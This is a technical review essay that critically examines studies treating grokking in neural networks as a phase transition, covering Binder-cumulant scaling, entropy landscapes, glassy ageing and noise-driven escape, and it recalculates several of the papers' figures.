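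Here m is the order parameter, which for magnets is the share pointing up minus the share pointing down, and the brackets denote averages. Linked magnets always have m = 1 or m = −1, so U₄ is 2/3. With a large number of unlinked magnets at x = 0, m follows a bell curve centered on zero, so U₄ is 0. As an ordinary magnet grows, U₄ approaches 2/3 below its transition temperature and 0 above it, so the curves for different sizes cross near the transition.

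At a first-order transition, U₄ can also dip below zero, because some samples are in one phase and some in the other. If 10% of samples have m = 1 and the rest have m close to 0, U₄ is about −2.3.

### Table size and hidden representations

Bi and colleagues use the prime p as the size of the system. A larger p gives a larger table of the same kind, with p² sums and p possible answers, while the network stays the same. They argue that widening the network would instead change the model. The control parameter is the training fraction f.

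Their order parameter, the spectral head-tail contrast (HTC), compares how much the hidden activations vary in their five leading directions with how much they vary in the other 123, on sums outside the training set:

$$m_{\mathrm{HTC}} = \log\frac{v_1 + \dots + v_5}{v_6 + \dots + v_{128}}$$

where vⱼ is the share of the variance in direction j. An HTC of 3 means that the five leading directions hold about 20 times as much variance as all the others. Bi and colleagues expect HTC to rise with generalization because networks that solve modular addition represent the numbers with a few regular waves.

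All the networks were two-layer transformers of width 128, trained with AdamW (Adam with weight decay) at a learning rate of 0.0005, a weight decay of 1 and batches of 512. The coarse sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten fractions from 0.15 to 0.80. A denser sweep covered six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions from 0.36 to 0.46. Each combination had 50 random seeds, which shared one training set and so differed only in their starting weights and the course of training.

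### Signs of a transition

HTC rose gradually with f for small primes. For larger primes it rose more steeply, and the steep part stayed near the same fraction. The two sweeps gave the following results:

| Measurement | Coarse sweep | Dense sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction at which Binder curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Advantage of a power law over saturation (ΔAIC) | 11.4 | 16.8 |
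| Lowest U₄, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The crossings did not drift significantly with p in either sweep, and the difference between 0.390 and 0.418 is smaller than the spread in the coarse sweep. The exact position depends partly on which crossings one counts. Bi and colleagues kept only those in the main cluster, but their original analysis of the coarse addition data gave 0.411.

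That original analysis put the crossings at 0.431 for multiplication and 0.465 for subtraction. Power and colleagues had pointed out that if a network receives numbers as arbitrary symbols, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1. Addition and multiplication should therefore have nearly the same boundary, and the estimates agree to within their spread.

Binder crossings are harder to interpret for HTC than for a magnet, because HTC has no symmetry between positive and negative values. If HTC values across seeds follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, then U₄ = (2/3)/(1 + s²/μ²)². The curves for two primes then cross wherever their s/μ ratios are equal, and this ratio depends on where zero lies on the HTC scale. Counting three leading directions instead of five moves the zero, but Bi and colleagues found consistent crossings with either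 choice, though counting ten weakened the pattern.

They argue that crossings remain informative without the symmetry if HTC follows a standard scaling form, in which the curves for all sizes coincide after rescaling. They could not establish such a form. Their estimates of 1/ν, the exponent that determines how fast the transition sharpens, ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on the pair of primes.

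For the fluctuations, they compared two formulas for the peak variance between seeds: a power law in p, and a curve that levels off as 1 − e^(−bp). The power law scored better by 11.4 on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which weighs how well a formula fits against its number of parameters. That difference corresponds to relative odds of about 300 to 1. This is strong evidence against that levelling-off curve, but the variance could still follow a different curve that levels off beyond p = 397.

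Their susceptibility is the variance of HTC multiplied by the number of seeds, which is always 50, instead of by the size of the system. It therefore grows only because the variance grows, whereas for the linked magnets the variance would stay constant. The variance could grow without a transition if the HTC values of memorizing and generalizing networks differ more in larger tables.

### The unresolved order of the transition

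In the dense sweep, U₄ dipped below zero for the two largest primes, which suggests a first-order transition like the one Rubin and colleagues predict. Networks near such a transition should form two groups, one for each phase. But Bi and colleagues found only one peak in the distribution of HTC across seeds, so they leave the order of the transition unresolved.

With 50 seeds, one outlier can make U₄ negative. If 49 seeds have an HTC of 1 and the last has 4.5, U₄ is about −0.6. Bi and colleagues recognize this problem and advise against calling the transition first-order if removing extreme seeds weakens the dip and no second group appears. The single peak is also limited evidence against a first-order transition, because one of their two tests for separate groups requires similar numbers of seeds on each side of a gap and would miss a small second group.

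### A boundary set by slow runs

Bi and colleagues average HTC over the last 1,000 steps of each run. They stop a run before step 40,000 only after the network has generalized, trained for at least 5,000 more steps and settled.

All the signs of a transition could still appear if the boundary is only the training fraction at which networks typically take 40,000 steps to generalize. The variance between seeds would peak where about half the runs generalize within that limit. If the number of steps needed depends mainly on f, the boundary would be at a similar fraction for every prime. If larger primes give more uniform delays, the curve would sharpen as p increases. Just below the boundary, a few unusually fast seeds would be outliers and could make U₄ negative.

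Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* that delays become more uniform as the modulus p grows. They trained 350 two-layer networks on modular addition with seven moduli, using full-batch gradients, and recorded when each network reached 50% test accuracy. The standard deviation of this time divided by its mean fell roughly as p^(−0.71). At that rate, the ratio at p = 251 would be about a third of its value at p = 53.

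Chen, Wang and colleagues interpret this as critical scaling, treating the training epoch as inverse temperature. They also order the neurons so that strongly coupled ones are neighbours, merge adjacent pairs, and calculate five critical exponents from the change in the couplings. These agree with more direct estimates to within 10%. But three of the direct estimates come from fits in which the distance from the transition varies only by a factor of about three, which is a short range for establishing a power law.

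Their ensemble consists of separate training runs that each go through the transition over time, and they call their thermodynamic terms effective descriptions. A narrowing spread of delays is also compatible with deterministic drift. Each seed in their experiment had its own random training set, and the choice of examples should matter less in a larger table. In their main experiment, with p = 97, all 30 networks reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182.

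Other finite-size studies examine change during training. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) varies the size of the network and measures "avalanches" in its gradients. The exponent that relates the largest avalanches to network size crosses 1 at grokking. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) reports a similar crossing for addition modulo 47 and 59. Starting 100 to 200 epochs before generalization, the exponent differed between runs that grokked and runs that did not, so it may be a useful early warning. Neither result shows what the networks would do at equilibrium.

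### Evidence from smaller training sets

Other experiments with modular addition found generalization at training fractions well below 0.39. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), a one-layer transformer grokked addition modulo 113 when trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, but not on 10% or 20% within 40,000 epochs. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues trained 200 one-layer transformers on 1,500 to 2,050 of the same sums, or 12 to 16%. Some generalized fully after millions of epochs at middling accuracy. They expected more to do so with longer training.

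These fractions may not apply exactly to Bi and colleagues' networks. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that larger models need fewer examples to generalize, so the boundary depends on the architecture. For the same reason, keeping the width at 128 while p grows could shift the boundary, as Bi and colleagues acknowledge.

Varma and colleagues explain the data threshold by efficiency, which is how strongly a network can favour the right answer for a given total weight size. Memorizing more examples requires larger weights, but a general rule requires the same weight size however many examples there are. Above a critical number of examples, the general rule is more efficient, so weight decay favours it. They predict that this number doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay.

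They tested this by training networks on the full table until they generalized, then continuing on a smaller subset. Test accuracy fell sharply when the subset was below a certain size, a loss of generalization they call "ungrokking". This size was almost the same for every strength of weight decay. In Bi and colleagues' map for p = 113, by contrast, the boundary of the grokking region shifts with weight decay. A boundary set by slow runs should shift in this way, because networks usually take longer to grok with weaker weight decay.

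Theory also suggests that the boundary should not stay at a fixed fraction for networks that have finished training. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in two-layer networks with squared activations, solutions that separate right answers from wrong ones by a large margin, relative to their largest weight, generalize from about p^(5/3) examples, a fraction of the table that falls as p^(−1/3). With this scaling, a boundary at 0.5 for p = 53 would fall to about 0.3 for p = 251, but Bi and colleagues found no significant drift. The comparison is only suggestive, because the proof concerns a different architecture and gives a sufficient number of examples, not the minimum.

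### Changing the length of training

Repeating the dense sweep with longer training would test whether slow runs set the boundary, because an equilibrium boundary would not move. In Power and colleagues' experiment on permutations, each percentage point of data removed lengthened the time to generalize by 40 to 50%. If the same holds near the boundary in modular addition, training ten times longer would lower a boundary set by slow runs from 0.42 to about 0.36.

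Part of this test needs no new training. Bi and colleagues recorded each network every 25 steps, so they could recalculate the boundary as if all runs had ended at 10,000 or 20,000 steps. If slow runs set the boundary, it should fall by about two points each time the number of training steps doubles. Two doublings would lower it by about four points, twice the spread of the crossings in the dense sweep.

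Testing whether the boundary eventually stops moving would require several budgets. According to Varma and colleagues, the time to grok grows faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks, so each doubling of the budget should move the boundary less than the last.

Even a boundary that stops moving might not be the equilibrium one. If the memorizing state is metastable and noise is too weak to carry the network out of it, longer training lowers the boundary only to the spinodal, the fraction below which that state can trap the network. Ungrokking offers a second check because it approaches the boundary from the generalizing side. At equilibrium, both directions should give the same boundary. A gap that closes with longer training would indicate slow relaxation, while one that persists would suggest that the networks are trapped. Bi and colleagues do not report comparing training budgets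 or approaching the boundary from the generalizing side.

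## The entropy landscape of a transformer that groks

Bi and colleagues could not tell whether the networks below their boundary were trapped behind a barrier or merely slow. Zhang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) looked for the barrier directly. They estimated how much of a transformer's weight space belongs to each combination of training loss and test accuracy, and found no barrier between the memorizing networks and the generalizing ones. They concluded that grokking is not a first-order transition and resembles the relaxation of a glass. Their runs probably had no barrier, but the measurement alone does not establish either conclusion.

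### Entropy as a volume of weight space

Zhang and colleagues define the Boltzmann entropy of a network as

$$S(\ln L, A) = \ln V(\ln L, A)$$

where V is the volume of weight settings with training loss L and test accuracy A. Only differences in S matter. If S is 10 higher for one combination than for another, the first takes up about 22,000 times as much volume.

At each training loss, one test accuracy has the highest entropy. A network drawn at random from all networks with that loss would most likely have an accuracy close to it. Zhang and colleagues call the curve joining these highest-entropy accuracies the equilibrium curve. An entropy barrier would appear as a band of intermediate accuracies with less volume than the memorizing state, so a network would be unlikely to cross it.

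Unrestricted weights would make V infinite, so they confined the weights to a box, with different limits for different layers. They chose limits wide enough to cover the values that ordinary training reaches.

### Wang–Landau sampling

Drawing random networks cannot measure V, because almost all of them have a high loss. The physicists Wang and Landau published a way around this in 2001. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, apply it to networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, which makes the steps easy to state:

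1. Give every combination of training and test accuracy the same estimated volume, g = 1.
2. Flip a few random weights and compute the accuracies of the changed network.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g_old/g_new), which discourages moves to combinations with a large g.
4. Multiply g for the current combination by a factor f, which starts at e ≈ 2.718.
5. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace f with √f. Repeat until f is almost 1.

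Suppose there are only two combinations and the first has 1,000 times the volume of the second. At first the walk spends nearly all its time in the first combination, and each step there raises that combination's g. Once the ratio of the two g values matches the ratio of the volumes, 1,000 to 1, the acceptance rule offsets the difference in volume and the walk spends equal time in both.

Zhang and colleagues used a version for continuous weights, in which each weight moves like a particle with a velocity. The slope of the current entropy estimate acts as a force that pushes the network away from combinations it has visited often. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no slope, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation based on how far the right answer's score exceeds the highest score among the wrong answers. The map for modular addition took 60 million updates, or roughly 6,000 GPU-hours.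 They stopped when the map no longer changed substantially, a looser criterion than the one in step 5.

### The maps for three tasks

The network was a one-layer transformer of width 128. It trained on three operations modulo 67, each with a random half of the 4,489 pairs: x + y, x² + y and x³ + xy² + y. With AdamW and a weight decay of 1, it grokked the first two, with a longer delay on the second. It never learned the third, which Power and colleagues' networks had also failed to learn.

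When test accuracy was plotted against log training loss, the training path for the first two tasks was roughly L-shaped. The loss fell while accuracy stayed low, and then accuracy rose at low loss. Zhang and colleagues found no dip in entropy along this second part of the path. The equilibrium curve was continuous at low loss and lay far above the training path for most of the run. So at the loss of a memorizing network, most weight settings in the box generalize much better than the one AdamW reached.

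For the third task, the equilibrium curve also stayed low. Some weight settings reached about 20% test accuracy, compared with 1.5% for guessing, but they were not typical. This gives the method some credibility, since it distinguishes a task that training learns late from one it doesn't learn.

In other networks, how well high-entropy states generalize compared with trained ones depends on the task and the amount of data. *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), by the same four researchers, reports an advantage for high-entropy states in several machine-learning tasks, with a larger advantage in narrow networks. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reported that typical solutions generalize well on a small spiral-shaped data set. But Pakman and colleagues found that gradient training beat the typical solution in every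 case they tried on images of digits and clothing. With 30 digits as training data, their basic network had a typical test accuracy of 28.5%, against 58.7% after gradient descent. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap usually shrank as the amount of data grew.

### The case against a first-order transition

Rubin and colleagues' theory has no memorizing state, and its calculation for modular addition uses the whole addition table, leaving no test set. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the theory as placing memorization and generalization in two free-energy minima, and they present their own result as overturning it. They suggest that the disagreement probably comes from differences in architecture and training data.

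The order parameters differ too. Rubin and colleagues track single neurons, each with its own barrier. In their mixed phase, the neurons are independent given the network's average error, so the number of aligned neurons has a single most likely value. A map of entropy against test accuracy could therefore look smooth even for their networks. They also predict that the network's average output changes continuously while individual neurons jump, so a continuous accuracy curve is consistent with their theory.

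All the maps use a training fraction of 0.5 and a modulus of 67. In a first-order transition, the barrier around the metastable state disappears at the spinodal. Bi and colleagues put the boundary for their two-layer transformers at a training fraction of about 0.4. If the one-layer network has a similar boundary, its memorizing state could have a barrier at 0.4 and none at 0.5. Continuity at a single modulus is also weak evidence against a first-order transition, because any jump is smoothed out in a finite system.

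A map with only two variables can also hide a barrier. Suppose the low-loss weight settings form two separate regions with these volumes:

| Test accuracy | 0% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First region | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Second region | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 100 | 110 | 1,001 | 10,000 |

The total rises steadily, so the map shows no barrier. But a network that starts in the first region has fewer and fewer settings available as its accuracy improves, and it can enter the second region only by raising its loss. In practice, the second region's settings at 30% and 60% might be damaged versions of a generalizing network, which no memorizing network passes through. The sampler can move between the regions through settings with a higher loss, so its map would look smooth despite the gap.

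The limits on the weights matter because there are so many weights. In a box with 200,000 dimensions, widening every side by 1% adds about 2,000 to the log of the volume. If the entropies of memorizing and generalizing networks depend even slightly differently on the limits, a small change in the limits could alter which entropy is higher. The maps also count all points in the box equally, whereas weight decay favours small weights, so the equilibrium curve is not the equilibrium of the AdamW runs drawn on the same map.

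The training runs are better evidence that there was no barrier. Zhang and colleagues trained on the full batch, so no sampling noise could have carried the network over one. Adam's momentum can carry it over small bumps, but a long wait for a chance fluctuation cannot explain these delays.

### Fixed weight norm and the WanD optimizer

If grokking comes from falling out of equilibrium, a network that generalizes promptly should stay close to the equilibrium curve. Zhang and colleagues tested this by rescaling the weights after every step to keep their norm, √(Σw²), at 30. Liu and colleagues had already shown that fixing the norm can remove grokking. With the norm fixed, networks of width 32, 64 and 128 learned modular addition without a long delay, all in almost the same number of steps. Their paths ran just below the equilibrium curve.

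This agrees with the glass interpretation, but the constraint also changes the landscape. At a norm of 30, the sampler found no severely memorizing networks. Training may have stayed close to equilibrium because the constraint had removed the places where it could get stuck. That would fit an explanation based on weight norm equally well.

They then built an optimizer, WanD, from the sampling method. It estimates entropy as a function of training loss alone, since an optimizer must not use test data, and moves the weights with the force

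$$-\frac{dS}{d\ln L}\,\nabla \ln L$$

plus friction and random kicks. The gradient of ln L is the gradient of L divided by L, so it need not fade as the loss becomes small. On modular addition, WanD generalized with little delay while the weight norm rose to about 175. A network can therefore generalize with large weights, contrary to accounts in which generalization has to wait for the norm to shrink. It remains possible that shrinking weights set the delay under AdamW.

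WanD and AdamW both took about 2,000 steps to generalize in this comparison. WanD had a short delay between fitting the training data and generalizing because it fitted the training data later. In the glass analogy, WanD avoided rapid cooling but did not speed up relaxation. A hybrid of the two optimizers learned x² + y nearly three times as fast as AdamW, but the comparison is unfair because the formula for mixing them uses test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also report that WanD is sensitive to its settings and becomes unstable near generalization.

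### The glass reading and its missing tests

The glass interpretation treats the early fit to the training data as rapid cooling. Adam lowers the loss too fast for the weights to reach the typical, generalizing configurations. The gradients are small at low loss, so the network then approaches those configurations slowly.

The analogy with glass is weakest on what causes the motion. Thermal agitation drives relaxation in a real glass, but the full-batch AdamW runs had no equivalent. Slow movement of the weights under small gradients and weight decay fits the definition of deterministic drift at least as well as it fits glassy relaxation.

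A system can be slow without being a glass. Glasses also characteristically show ageing, which *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) defines as the decay of correlations over times comparable to the age of the system. An ageing network would take roughly another 1,000 steps to stop resembling its current state if it had trained for 1,000, and roughly another 100,000 if it had trained for 100,000. Zhang and colleagues did not measure these correlations.

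They also did not vary the cooling rate. One test would be to bring several networks to the same training loss at different speeds, then continue training them all with identical settings. If the glass interpretation is right, the networks that reached that loss faster should take longer to generalize. WanD comes closest to this test, but it changes the noise and the force on the weights as well as the speed.

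A third test would compare the relaxation with a known law. *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine* (2025) does this for a different kind of network, whose energy falls in proportion to the logarithm of time. After a long waiting time, some of its layers keep more than 1/e of their correlation throughout the measurement's 500,000 time steps. For a transformer that groks, the gap between the training path and the equilibrium curve would be natural to track over time, but Zhang and colleagues did not fit such a law.

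### Entropic diffusion

Kozyrev also holds that generalizing networks occupy the larger volume, but he attributes the delay to a random walk across the surface of zero training loss and to an entropy barrier on that surface. To explain the effect of data, he supposes that each additional training example shrinks the surface by the same factor. The entropy of the memorizing region and the height of the barrier then fall in proportion to the number of examples added, because the random walk has less space to explore. The delay therefore falls exponentially as data are added, which matches the shape of Power and colleagues' result for permutations.

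That result is harder to reconcile with his other claim, that the delay is the square of the memorization time. When the training set shrank from 30% to 25% of the table, the time to generalize grew five- to eightfold. Under the square law, memorizing the smaller set would have to take 2.2 to 2.8 times as long, although a smaller set should be no harder to memorize. Power and colleagues report only that memorization took between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, which is too broad a range to test the square law.

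Kozyrev ran no experiments. Zhang and colleagues' maps are evidence against his proposed barrier, though the earlier doubts about projection apply here too. Their full-batch runs are a bigger problem for his explanation, because the network generalized without the noise that his random walk requires.

### Swapping parameters

In August 2026, a group that included all four of these researchers published some of the missing measurements in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They trained the same kind of transformer on x² + y modulo 67, with 30% of the pairs held out for testing and 20 runs per setting. They again used the full batch, and added tiny Gaussian noise to the weights as a probe. They now claim only that there are no "macroscopic" barriers.

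They first measured how far the weights moved in 20 epochs. This distance fell from about 1 at the start to about 0.01 by epoch 100, and towards 0.0001 by epoch 10,000. They then compared the length s of the path with the straight-line distance R between its ends. If R² grows as s^α, the path has a fractal dimension of

$$D_f = \frac{2}{\alpha}$$

A straight line has α = 2 and dimension 1, and a random walk has α = 1 and dimension 2. Once training accuracy reached 99%, the dimension fell to about 1 and stayed there for a long time.

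For the third measurement, Chan and colleagues trained a network for some waiting time, copied it, gave each copy different probe noise and tracked the correlation between the copies' weights. Copies made at the start diverged early, kept a steady correlation during memorization and diverged again later. Copies made after 100 or 1,000 epochs stayed almost perfectly correlated for a long time.

Chan and colleagues interpret this dependence on waiting time as ageing, but any process that slows down and becomes more stable would also keep later copies together. Three waiting times are too few to show that the relaxation time grows in proportion to age, and the experiment measures the correlation between two copies, not the correlation of one network with its own past.

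Chan and colleagues' measurements fit deterministic drift better than they fit a random walk or escape by chance. They report that the path began to wander only after the network had generalized, and that slightly perturbed copies of the network diverged on a similar timescale. The network therefore left the plateau along a nearly straight path, and the copies stayed together along it. In an ordinary glass, by contrast, molecules rattle back and forth in cages formed by their neighbours and travel a long way for little net movement. However, the dimension comes from windows of only 20 epochs and, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, depends on the window.

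Chan and colleagues also borrowed a technique from simulations of glasses, where exchanging the identities of particles helps a stuck system rearrange. When a layer's fractal dimension fell below 1.1, they swapped random pairs of weights within it, moving about 2% of the layer's weights each time. They undid the swaps if the training loss exceeded its value at the start of training. Adam with swaps generalized after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for AdamW.

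The experiment shows that strong disturbances can shorten the delay, as larger Gaussian noise also did, but it doesn't identify what causes the delay in an undisturbed network. The limit on the loss is so loose that a swap can undo most of what the network has memorized, and the network may then follow a new training path instead of escaping from the old one. Swaps don't change the weight norm, however, so they can't directly shrink the weights.

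### Comparing independently trained networks

Physicists who study spin glasses, which are magnets with random interactions, compare separate copies of a system that have the same random interactions. Every pair of copies is about equally similar in a simple phase, but in a glassy phase the similarity can take many values, because the copies settle into different valleys, some more alike than others.

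Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, measured the overlap between pairs of networks trained on modular addition with p = 113. They trained 64 networks: 16 each on 25%, 30% and 40% of the addition table, and 16 on random labels. Only the 40% group had enough networks that generalized for the planned comparison. Between the plateau and the end of training, the standard deviation of the overlap rose about 5.6-fold, from 0.0044 to 0.0247.

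This widening is weak evidence for or against glassiness. Reordering a network's neurons leaves its function unchanged, so Opus and Lu had to match the neurons of each pair before comparing weights. Their code reordered the weights but not the biases, which changed what the networks computed, and the resulting error could differ between the two stages of training. They also did not run the planned comparison with random labels, which could have shown whether longer training widens the overlaps by itself. The outcome was "undetermined" under the rules of the analysis they had registered in advance.

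This error doesn't affect their training times, which are more informative. At 30%, 11 of the 16 networks generalized within the limit of 40,000 epochs, and all 11 passed 50% test accuracy between epochs 28,861 and 37,838. A limit of 25,000 epochs would have counted all of them as failures, so slow runs could create an apparent boundary like the one in Bi and colleagues' experiment. The networks at each fraction shared a single random training set, so the effect of the fraction itself remains uncertain.

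At 40%, all 16 networks generalized, but they first reached lasting 99% accuracy anywhere from about epoch 3,400 to 25,800. They had the same training set and settings and differed only in their random seeds. Drift from starting weights of nearly equal size should produce a much narrower spread, like the one Chen, Wang and colleagues found. The wide spread could come from a random escape after an initial settling period, or from a drift whose speed depends strongly on the features a network happens to start with. Sixteen networks are too few to establish the shape of the distribution.

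## Noise-driven escape in deep linear networks

Ersoy and Wiesner make the most direct case for activated escape. In June 2026 they published experiments on a network simple enough that they could calculate its metastable states. They deliberately trapped the network in one of these states and measured how long SGD took to escape. The delays were long and depended on the learning rate roughly as the Kramers–Arrhenius law predicts. But several of the paper's numbers are inconsistent with each other, and it is doubtful that minibatch noise caused the escapes.

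### How weight decay creates a barrier

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, with no nonlinear step between them. The output is linear in the input, but the loss is non-convex in the weights because they enter it as a product.

The data contain features, which here are independent directions in which the input predicts the output. Each feature has a strength s, a singular value of the covariance between inputs and outputs. Let m be the strength with which the network has learned one feature. If all L layers contribute equally, each contributes m^(1/L), and the squares of these contributions add up to L·m^(2/L). The loss for that feature, including weight decay, is then

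$$E(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}(m-s)^2 + \tfrac{L\lambda}{2}\,m^{2/L}$$

Setting the slope to zero gives the stationary condition

$$m - s + \lambda\,m^{2/L-1} = 0$$

With two layers this is m = s − λ, so the learned strength falls smoothly to zero as weight decay increases. With three layers the condition becomes λ = (s − m)·m^(1/3). The right-hand side is zero at m = 0, peaks at m = s/4 and returns to zero at m = s, so the equation has two solutions for any λ below the peak. The larger is a minimum where the network has learned the feature, and the smaller is the top of a barrier.

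As λ increases, the two solutions approach each other, meet and disappear, which mathematicians call a saddle-node bifurcation. It happens at the critical weight decay

$$\lambda_c = \frac{L}{L-2}\left(\frac{(L-2)\,s}{2(L-1)}\right)^{2(L-1)/L}$$

For L = 3 this is 3(s/4)^(4/3). The unlearned state, m = 0, is a local minimum at every positive λ, because the penalty m^(2/3) rises infinitely steeply from zero.

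Each feature has its own critical value of λ, a result that Ersoy and Wiesner credit to a companion paper, *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026). In their experiments, a three-layer network learned two features with strengths of 0.8 and 0.9. The formula gives critical values of about 0.351 and 0.411, and the test error jumped at 0.36 and 0.42 when they changed λ in steps of 0.01.

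This agreement supports the calculation of where the learned states disappear, but it doesn't demonstrate hysteresis. One appendix describes the sweep as raising λ from zero, and another as lowering it. Only the upward sweep should produce jumps at these values. In a downward sweep, a network at m = 0 would stay there after λ fell below λ_c unless noise moved it.

### The trapping runs

For the main experiment, Ersoy and Wiesner used 512 training examples, batches of 64, a learning rate of 0.08 and λ = 0.32. They repeated each run with 50 random seeds. Networks that started from random weights learned both features in about 10 epochs, or passes through the data.

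To trap a network in a rank-1 state, where it uses only one feature, they first trained it at λ = 0.361, which left it with the stronger feature, and then lowered λ to 0.32. It stayed in that state for about 5,500 epochs before it abruptly learned the second feature. A network first trained at λ = 0.43, where it lost both features, took more than 7,000 epochs to learn one and more than 10,000 in total to learn both.

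These runs show that a network's history can lengthen a delay from 10 epochs to thousands. They don't show how a network would get trapped in ordinary training, since the networks with random starting weights did not get trapped. An account of grokking needs to explain how this could happen, because grokking runs start from random weights and keep weight decay fixed.

Training and test error also fell together in these runs, so there was no memorization plateau. To separate the two errors, Ersoy and Wiesner trained a rank-1 network on only 25 examples, with λ = 0.0025 and a learning rate of 0.1. The test error stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 epochs, then fell sharply toward it. The training error never came close to zero, because a linear network cannot memorize noisy answers. Ersoy and Wiesner therefore argue that grokking does not require memorization.

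The 25-example run has a stated batch size of 64, which is larger than the whole training set. Unless the run sampled examples with replacement, every step used all 25 and there was no minibatch noise to drive an escape. The barrier was also tiny. For small λ and three layers, its height is about λ³/(2s²), or roughly 10⁻⁸ here.

Deterministic drift could produce the same delay. If each layer's contribution to the weaker feature started at just under 0.01, the average gradient would outweigh weight decay and the feature would emerge after about 1,500 steps without any noise. This estimate is calculated from the stated settings, but the paper does not report how much of the weaker feature remained at the start.

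### The Arrhenius fit

Ersoy and Wiesner tested the escape law by measuring the delay before escape from the rank-1 trap at five learning rates η between 0.0005 and 0.005. They kept the batch size B at 64 and averaged over 50 seeds at each rate. The logarithm of the delay was nearly linear in B/η (R² = 0.991). From the slope they estimated a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05, about 50 times the 0.003 they had calculated from the loss.

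The experiment used only one batch size, so it cannot separate the effect of noise from that of smaller steps, which lengthen the delay under drift too. The good fit is still some evidence against a power law, because if the delays had followed 1/η or any other power of η, a straight line through their logarithms at these five rates would have had an R² of about 0.91.

The fit also omits the 1/η factor in the prefactor of the escape law, so part of the fitted slope comes from this factor rather than from a barrier.

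That factor also makes the expected delays very long. The same trap held a network for about 5,500 epochs at a learning rate of 0.08. At 0.0005, the prefactor alone would increase this to 880,000 epochs, and the exponential would increase it further. The paper gives the length of the trapping runs, 20,000 epochs, but not the length of the runs in the sweep.

Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the gap between 0.15 and 0.003 to the many other dimensions of weight space. In several dimensions, the prefactor depends on the curvature in every direction at the bottom of the well and at the top of the barrier. They multiply the logarithm of the ratio of these curvatures by T and add the result to the barrier as an entropic correction. But the law divides the barrier by T, so the T cancels and the correction only adds a constant. This moves the line up or down without changing its slope, so it cannot explain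 a slope 50 times too steep.

The correction also has the wrong sign. They argue that the well is narrow and the top of the barrier is broad, but the formula they start from gives a shorter wait before escape for that shape.

### Recalculating the barrier

For λ = 0.32 and s = 0.8, the paper places the top of the barrier at m = 0.41 and so reports a barrier of 0.003. But m = 0.41 does not satisfy the paper's own stationary condition, whose solutions are about 0.093 (the top of the barrier) and 0.343 (the learned state). A value of 0.41 would be correct for the learned state at λ = 0.29, another setting in the same plot.

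The table below gives values for both features, recalculated with the loss in the paper's appendix on barrier heights, which agrees with its stationary condition. The loss in the main text has a penalty smaller by a factor of L and would give critical values that differ from those observed.

| Quantity (L = 3) | s = 0.8 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| λ at which the learned state disappears | 0.351 | 0.411 |
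| λ at which both states have equal loss | 0.295 | 0.345 |
| Top of the barrier at λ = 0.32 | m ≈ 0.093 | m ≈ 0.054 |
| Learned state at λ = 0.32 | m ≈ 0.343 | m ≈ 0.496 |
| Barrier height from the unlearned state | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| Loss of the learned state minus loss of the unlearned one | +0.020 | −0.023 |

The two losses are equal at λ = (s/2)^(4/3), which is 84% of λ_c for any s. For the weaker feature this is 0.295, below the 0.32 used in the experiment. The rank-1 state in which the network was "trapped" therefore had the lowest loss, and learning the second feature would have raised it. The small offset between the predicted and observed critical values doesn't change this, because if the true critical value is 0.36, the losses are equal at about 0.30, still below 0.32.

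Noise can carry a network into a state with higher loss, but the network should return quickly because the barrier on the way back is only about 0.009, compared with 0.028 on the way out. Yet Ersoy and Wiesner describe the state with both features as the global minimum and the end point of training.

The plot's caption gives λ = 0.03 for the trapping runs, but the text and the appendix both give 0.32. At 0.03 the rank-1 state really would be metastable, though the barrier would be only about 0.00002. The Arrhenius sweep would still have the problem, because the paper gives λ = 0.32 for it throughout.

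The minibatch noise also seems far too weak to explain the escapes in the sweep. With the stated data, single-example gradients have a total variance of about 1 in the rank-1 state. Even if all this noise were along the escape direction, the temperature ησ²/(2B) would be about 0.00004 at the highest learning rate in the sweep. For the paper's barrier of 0.003, ΔE/T would be about 77, and the average escape time would be around 10³³ relaxation times. Either something other than a chance barrier crossing moved the networks, or the paper's description of the runs is incomplete.

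### Noise that vanishes with the weights

A fixed temperature is also the wrong model for this trap, because the noise disappears as the network forgets a feature. In a three-layer network, the gradient on one layer's contribution to a feature is proportional to the product of the other two layers' contributions. If each contribution is a, so that m = a³, one SGD step changes a by

$$\Delta a = \eta\,\big[a^2(s_B - m) - \lambda a\big]$$

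where s_B is the strength the feature appears to have in the minibatch. The randomness enters only through s_B, and the factor a² suppresses it when a is small. Weight decay is proportional to a, so it wins near zero. A minibatch can make a small contribution grow only if a is greater than about λ/s_B.

With λ = 0.32 and batches of 64, s_B averages 0.8 for the weaker feature and varies by about 0.16. Even a very unusual minibatch with s_B = 1.5 could enlarge the feature only if m were already above about 0.01. If m were lower, a would halve roughly every 27 steps, or three to four epochs. A network that had settled in the rank-1 state should therefore never have learned the second feature.

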